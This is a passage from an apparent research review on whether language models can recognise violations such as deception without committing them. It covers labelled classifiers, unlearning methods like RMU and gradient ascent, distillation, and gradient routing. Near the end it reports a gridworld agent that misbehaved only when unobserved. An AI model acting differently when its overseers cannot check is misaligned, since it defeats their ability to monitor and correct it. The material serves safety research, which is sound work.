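Nearly all these classifiers started as models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. Anthropic's began as versions of Claude, and the filters of Maini, O'Brien and Mendu and their colleagues began as smaller pretrained models. Much of the text used to pretrain such models contains abuse, fraud and crime, and people's reactions to them. The labelled examples may mainly have taught the classifiers which of the distinctions they could already make mattered to their developers, so these results don't show that 10,000 labelled pages can teach a model to recognise harm from scratch.

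The same objection applies to detectors trained on permitted text alone. T3 worked well on most of its tests with only 500 harmless examples, but the models that produce its embeddings were trained on far more text. If those models had already learned to separate insults from polite requests, T3 relied on knowledge of violations that was absent from its own training data.

General-purpose models can recognise many violations without a labelled training set for the task. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) instructed several of them, without giving examples, to answer 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones. They did better in many harm categories than Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained specifically to moderate content. This suggests that much of the ability comes from general training. However, that training includes post-training on what to refuse, and the general models may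 also have done better because they were more capable overall.

Researchers can separate what a classifier learns in pretraining from what it learns from labelled examples by giving the same examples to models with different pretraining. Longpre and colleagues did this for toxicity. They found that labelled examples almost made up for strict filtering of the pretraining data when models were tested on ToxiGen, but not on DynaHate, where people had written examples to fool a classifier. In other experiments, probes for medical text worked nearly as well on models that had learned almost no medicine, and probes for toxicity gained only about a percentage point when the pretraining data included 4chan posts. Labelled examples may therefore compensate well for filtering when violations have recognisable features, and less well when someone has disguised them.

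Even the filtered models in these comparisons had probably read some violations. A more decisive test would be to remove deception as thoroughly as possible from a model's pretraining data, including reports and condemnations of it, and then train the model on 10,000 labelled examples. If it recognised new kinds of deception as well as an ordinary model trained on the same examples, a developer could safely wait until after pretraining to show a model violations, at least for teaching it to recognise them. If it recognised only close copies of the examples, that would mean much of the success of today's small labelled sets depends on the violations that models read in pretraining.

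## What unlearning shows

A developer could also let a model read all the deception on the web, so that it learns the norm, and then remove its ability to deceive. Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning. It would combine the benefits of showing violations with those of filtering them, but only if a model can lose the ability to commit a violation and still recognise one. For example, the model would have to be able to explain why a letter to investors describes a Ponzi scheme, but unable to write such a letter.

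### How RMU scrambles one subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that later researchers often use as a baseline. RMU needs a "forget" set of texts on the subject to remove and a "retain" set that represents everything the model should keep. To remove dangerous biology, the researchers used research papers on the subject as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

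RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. It works on the activations at one layer, which we can write as $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ for a token $t$. Before training, the program picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and keeps it fixed. For text from the forget set, training pushes the new model's activations towards a large multiple of that direction by reducing the average of

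$$\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the size. For text from the retain set, it holds the activations close to those of the original model by reducing the average of

$$\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2.$$

Training minimises the first average plus $\alpha$ times the second, where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to preserving other abilities. After training, when the model processes text about dangerous biology, its later layers receive something close to noise.

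RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But it also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted it to keep.

This loss comes partly from the choice of retain set. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computer security, which could have served as near misses. RMU worked better without them, because training on such similar text could reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. The retain set was instead made up of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, which don't show the boundary between harmless and dangerous virology.

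The resulting boundary can be very crude. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that such a model can misbehave when an ordinary question contains a single term from the forget set. If a developer used RMU to make a model unlearn fraudulent letters, a harmless question about pension returns might also make it misbehave.

A model treated with RMU must still somehow distinguish the forget set from other text, or it could not scramble one and preserve the other. It therefore keeps a rough ability to recognise the subject. To recognise a violation, it would also have to distinguish a fraudulent letter from a warning about one, and nothing in RMU trains it to do that.

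The forget set is a collection of unwanted examples, so a developer who uses unlearning still has to find violations, although the set can be much smaller than the pretraining data. A badly chosen set can fail to remove the unwanted behavior or can damage the model. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. Forget sets chosen by matching words or passages often had little effect. A set chosen with the evaluation in mind suppressed the requested text almost completely, but damaged the model's handling of other songs and books. Deception would be harder to search for than the words of a song, because a search for deceptive sentences would also find many honest ones.

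### Unlearning from violations alone

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, presented unlearning as a way to align a model using only negative examples, here harmful questions paired with harmful answers. Their method relies on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Instead of changing the model's weights to make an answer more probable, it changes them to make the answer less probable:

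$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss on the harmful answer and $\lambda$ for the size of the step.

Harmful answers are easier to collect than good ones, because users report them and testers can provoke them automatically. Yao and colleagues report that their unlearning method aligned models better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, using 2% of the computing time.

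However, training a model against harmful answers doesn't teach it what to say instead. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, one model responded to a request for insults about someone's smelly hair with only blank space. Yao and colleagues accept this, arguing that a developer with few resources should first stop harmful answers, even if nonsense replaces them. For someone who wants a model to learn a norm, a blank is a poor result because it doesn't show whether the model can tell an insult from a polite remark.

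Gradient ascent by itself also damaged answers to harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, one model just repeated the heading "Answer". To prevent this, Yao and colleagues added ordinary questions and answers to the training. Their method therefore uses permitted examples, but not good answers to the harmful questions. The model learns what to avoid from violations, but it needs the permitted examples to preserve its other behavior.

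### Hidden knowledge

A model often still contains information it seems to have forgotten after unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that did not teach the facts in question, so a model could pass only if it still held them. They applied it to three unlearning methods, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent. When the facts dated from pretraining and unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, which shows that most of the information was still there but had been hard to reach.

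*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares unlearning with filtering. Rathi and Radford used the unlearning method RMU on a model that had learned medicine, then measured how much medical text it needed to regain its former ability. It needed one thirteenth as much as a model trained with token removal and two thirds as much as one trained with document filtering, even though it had been much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text before this retraining. The gap in recovery between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew. This agrees with *Deep Ignorance*, where circuit breaking hid biological knowledge that was still in the model, while filtering had kept the model from learning it.

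These results also limit what we can conclude from probes. Li, Pan and colleagues found that probes could extract hardly any of the dangerous knowledge from a model's activations after RMU. But Deeb and Roger point out that a probe may miss information stored in the weights that does not appear in the activations. If a probe found no deception in an unlearned model, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had forgotten how to deceive.

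RMU may do nearly the opposite of what a developer wants from the proposed compromise. A determined person can still restore the ability, while in ordinary use the scrambled activations probably keep the model from using its knowledge to explain what is wrong with a text.

### Toxic vectors that a model stops using

A developer may be able to stop a model from using an ability without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how preference training made GPT-2 medium, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, less toxic.

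They first trained a probe on the model's activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, with 94% accuracy. Each layer of a language model also stores thousands of vectors, each of which makes certain words more probable when the input triggers it. They looked for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe, and one of those they found promoted "garbage", "trash" and several swear words. Subtracting it from the activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector was connected to toxic writing and not just to the probe.

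Preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced toxicity further, to 0.208. Before this training, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, and afterwards with "work. I have been a fan of your work for a long".

The training had hardly changed the toxic vectors. Instead, it had made many tiny adjustments throughout the model, which together shifted its activations away from the regions that triggered those vectors. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

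A model can therefore represent a violation, and even keep the parts that would produce it, without committing it when given ordinary prompts. This weakens one argument for filtering, that a model which has learned a violation must be inclined to commit it. The argument about open-weight models is unaffected, because anyone who can change the weights may be able to reverse such a small adjustment.

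The experiment supports a narrower claim about recognition. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained their probe before the preference training and did not test whether the finished model could still tell toxic comments from harmless ones. It probably could, because its weights had changed so little. The vectors they studied also affect which words the model writes, and a model might use other parts to judge what it reads.

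RMU works less well on toxicity than on dangerous knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that RMU reduced toxicity only slightly, while the paper's own method reduced it more than any other tested. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that a propensity differs from specialised knowledge, and that a method suited to one may not suit the other.

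### Whether unlearned models still recognise violations

Few studies directly test whether an unlearned model can still recognise, explain or refuse what it has forgotten. The refusal experiments with medical questions tested filtered models, not unlearned ones. Researchers also disagree about what an unlearned model should do. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some want it to avoid the unwanted content, some want it to reply "I don't know", and others want it to answer like a model that never trained on the material. None of these goals requires the model to explain what is wrong with a request. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) counts blank output in response to harmful prompts as complete unlearning, but a user who pastes in a suspicious letter would learn nothing about the fraud from a blank reply.

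*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Kale and Harris collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless answers about 68 subjects, including disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). They trained models on both kinds of answer, used unlearning to remove the harmful kind, and then asked harmful and harmless questions about each subject. Another model scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were. The difference between the two scores, which they call separation, is high when a model helps with harmless questions but not harmful ones.

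The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Harmful and harmless answers | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| The same, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The same, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless answers, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
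| Harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. RMU kept more of the helpful answers but also left more of the harmful ones. Both did worse than training the original model to refuse. The best model had received no harmful answers in this training.

That last result is weaker support for learning from permitted examples than it looks, because the original model had already read about fraud and disinformation in pretraining and gone through post-training. It gave few harmful answers from the start, and the harmless examples mainly made it more helpful. Its low initial helpfulness score also suggests that the score partly measured familiarity with the style of the training answers.

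Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to violations that a model learned in pretraining. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could have told them apart partly by style. The models had also learned the harmful answers just before unlearning them, and Deeb and Roger found that testing on recently learned material can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

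Larger models may separate the two uses better. After RMU, separation rose from 0.26 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 in one with 32 billion. Part of that rise was already present in the original models, which scored 0.22 and 0.38. Kale and Harris scored only the models' written replies, so a low harm score could come from a model that recognised the request as harmful or from one that no longer understood it.

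### Teaching a new model from an unlearned one

If unlearning mostly hides an ability, a developer could train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The hidden ability does not show in those outputs, so the new model should not acquire it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to remove Korean from small models trained on English and Korean. They trained one of these models to imitate a model trained only on English, until the two behaved almost identically. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random weights, trained to give the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only one. Only the first model had kept some of its Korean, although all three behaved alike.

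Distillation also worked when the teacher model had undergone ordinary unlearning of Korean or of multiplication and division. To save computation, the researchers then tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. With enough noise, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. Only about 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. The method also made the removal of dangerous biology and computer security knowledge more durable.

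Distillation could in principle separate the ability to recognize fraud from the ability to write it, because the new model learns from its teacher's outputs. A teacher that explained frauds clearly but never wrote one would pass on the explanations. The developer would need a better teacher than most unlearning methods provide, though, because one that produced blanks or nonsense about fraud would pass those on instead.

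None of these experiments tested a norm, and the skills they removed are unusually easy to recognise without having them. A person who can't read Korean can identify its script, and a child who can't multiply can spot a multiplication sign. Kraft's advertisement has no such visible marker, and a model that understands enough to see why it is deceptive has most of what it would need to write it. A model that had learned to explain many such cases might then be able to use those explanations to deceive.

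### Confining an ability to a removable part

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) prepare a model for unlearning during training instead of afterwards. Each piece of training text normally adjusts weights throughout a model. With gradient routing, the developer chooses which part of the model each text can adjust. Text about viruses, for example, might change only a small set of added neurons, which the developer later deletes.

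The labels don't have to cover all the relevant text. Cloud and colleagues confined what one model learned from the word "California" to a single dimension of its activations. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words, although they hadn't routed those words there. They call this absorption, and suggest that once part of a model is useful for a subject, the model uses it for related text too and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

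Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could change only the removable part. Text labelled as something else trained the rest of the model with that part switched off, and unlabelled text trained everything. After the removable part was deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter did equally well on this test, but it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When the methods were compared at the same level of other knowledge, the new one removed more biology. It took about 6% more computation to train.

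Absorption would be valuable for unlearning deception, because nobody can label lies that were never exposed. But exposed lies may differ from unexposed ones, and it is unclear whether a part of the model trained on exposed lies would absorb the others.

One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. An agent moved around a grid where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The researchers could check which one it had reached only in some rounds, and the agent could tell which squares were under observation. Trained with ordinary rewards and penalties, it learned to avoid ghosts when they were observed and to go to nearby ones when they weren't. With gradient routing, the researchers used the observed rounds to train one module for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts, then relied on the first. The agent then headed for diamonds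 even when the researchers couldn't check.

This agent committed violations during training and stopped when the researchers switched off the part responsible. But this was a toy world, where reaching a ghost and reaching a diamond are separate acts. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that many abilities are entangled, so removing one may unavoidably harm another. Honesty and deception probably share a lot, including an understanding of what the listener believes.

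A removable part might be more useful if the developer kept it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in such a part could reveal when a model is using the ability confined there. A complete copy of the model could also serve as a classifier that screens a copy without the part. To get a single model that recognises fraud but does not commit it, the developer might train the removable part only on fraudulent letters and the rest of the model on court rulings and consumer warnings. The remaining model would still learn from the rulings how each fraud works, and an experiment would have to show whether this knowledge is enough for it to write fraudulent letters.
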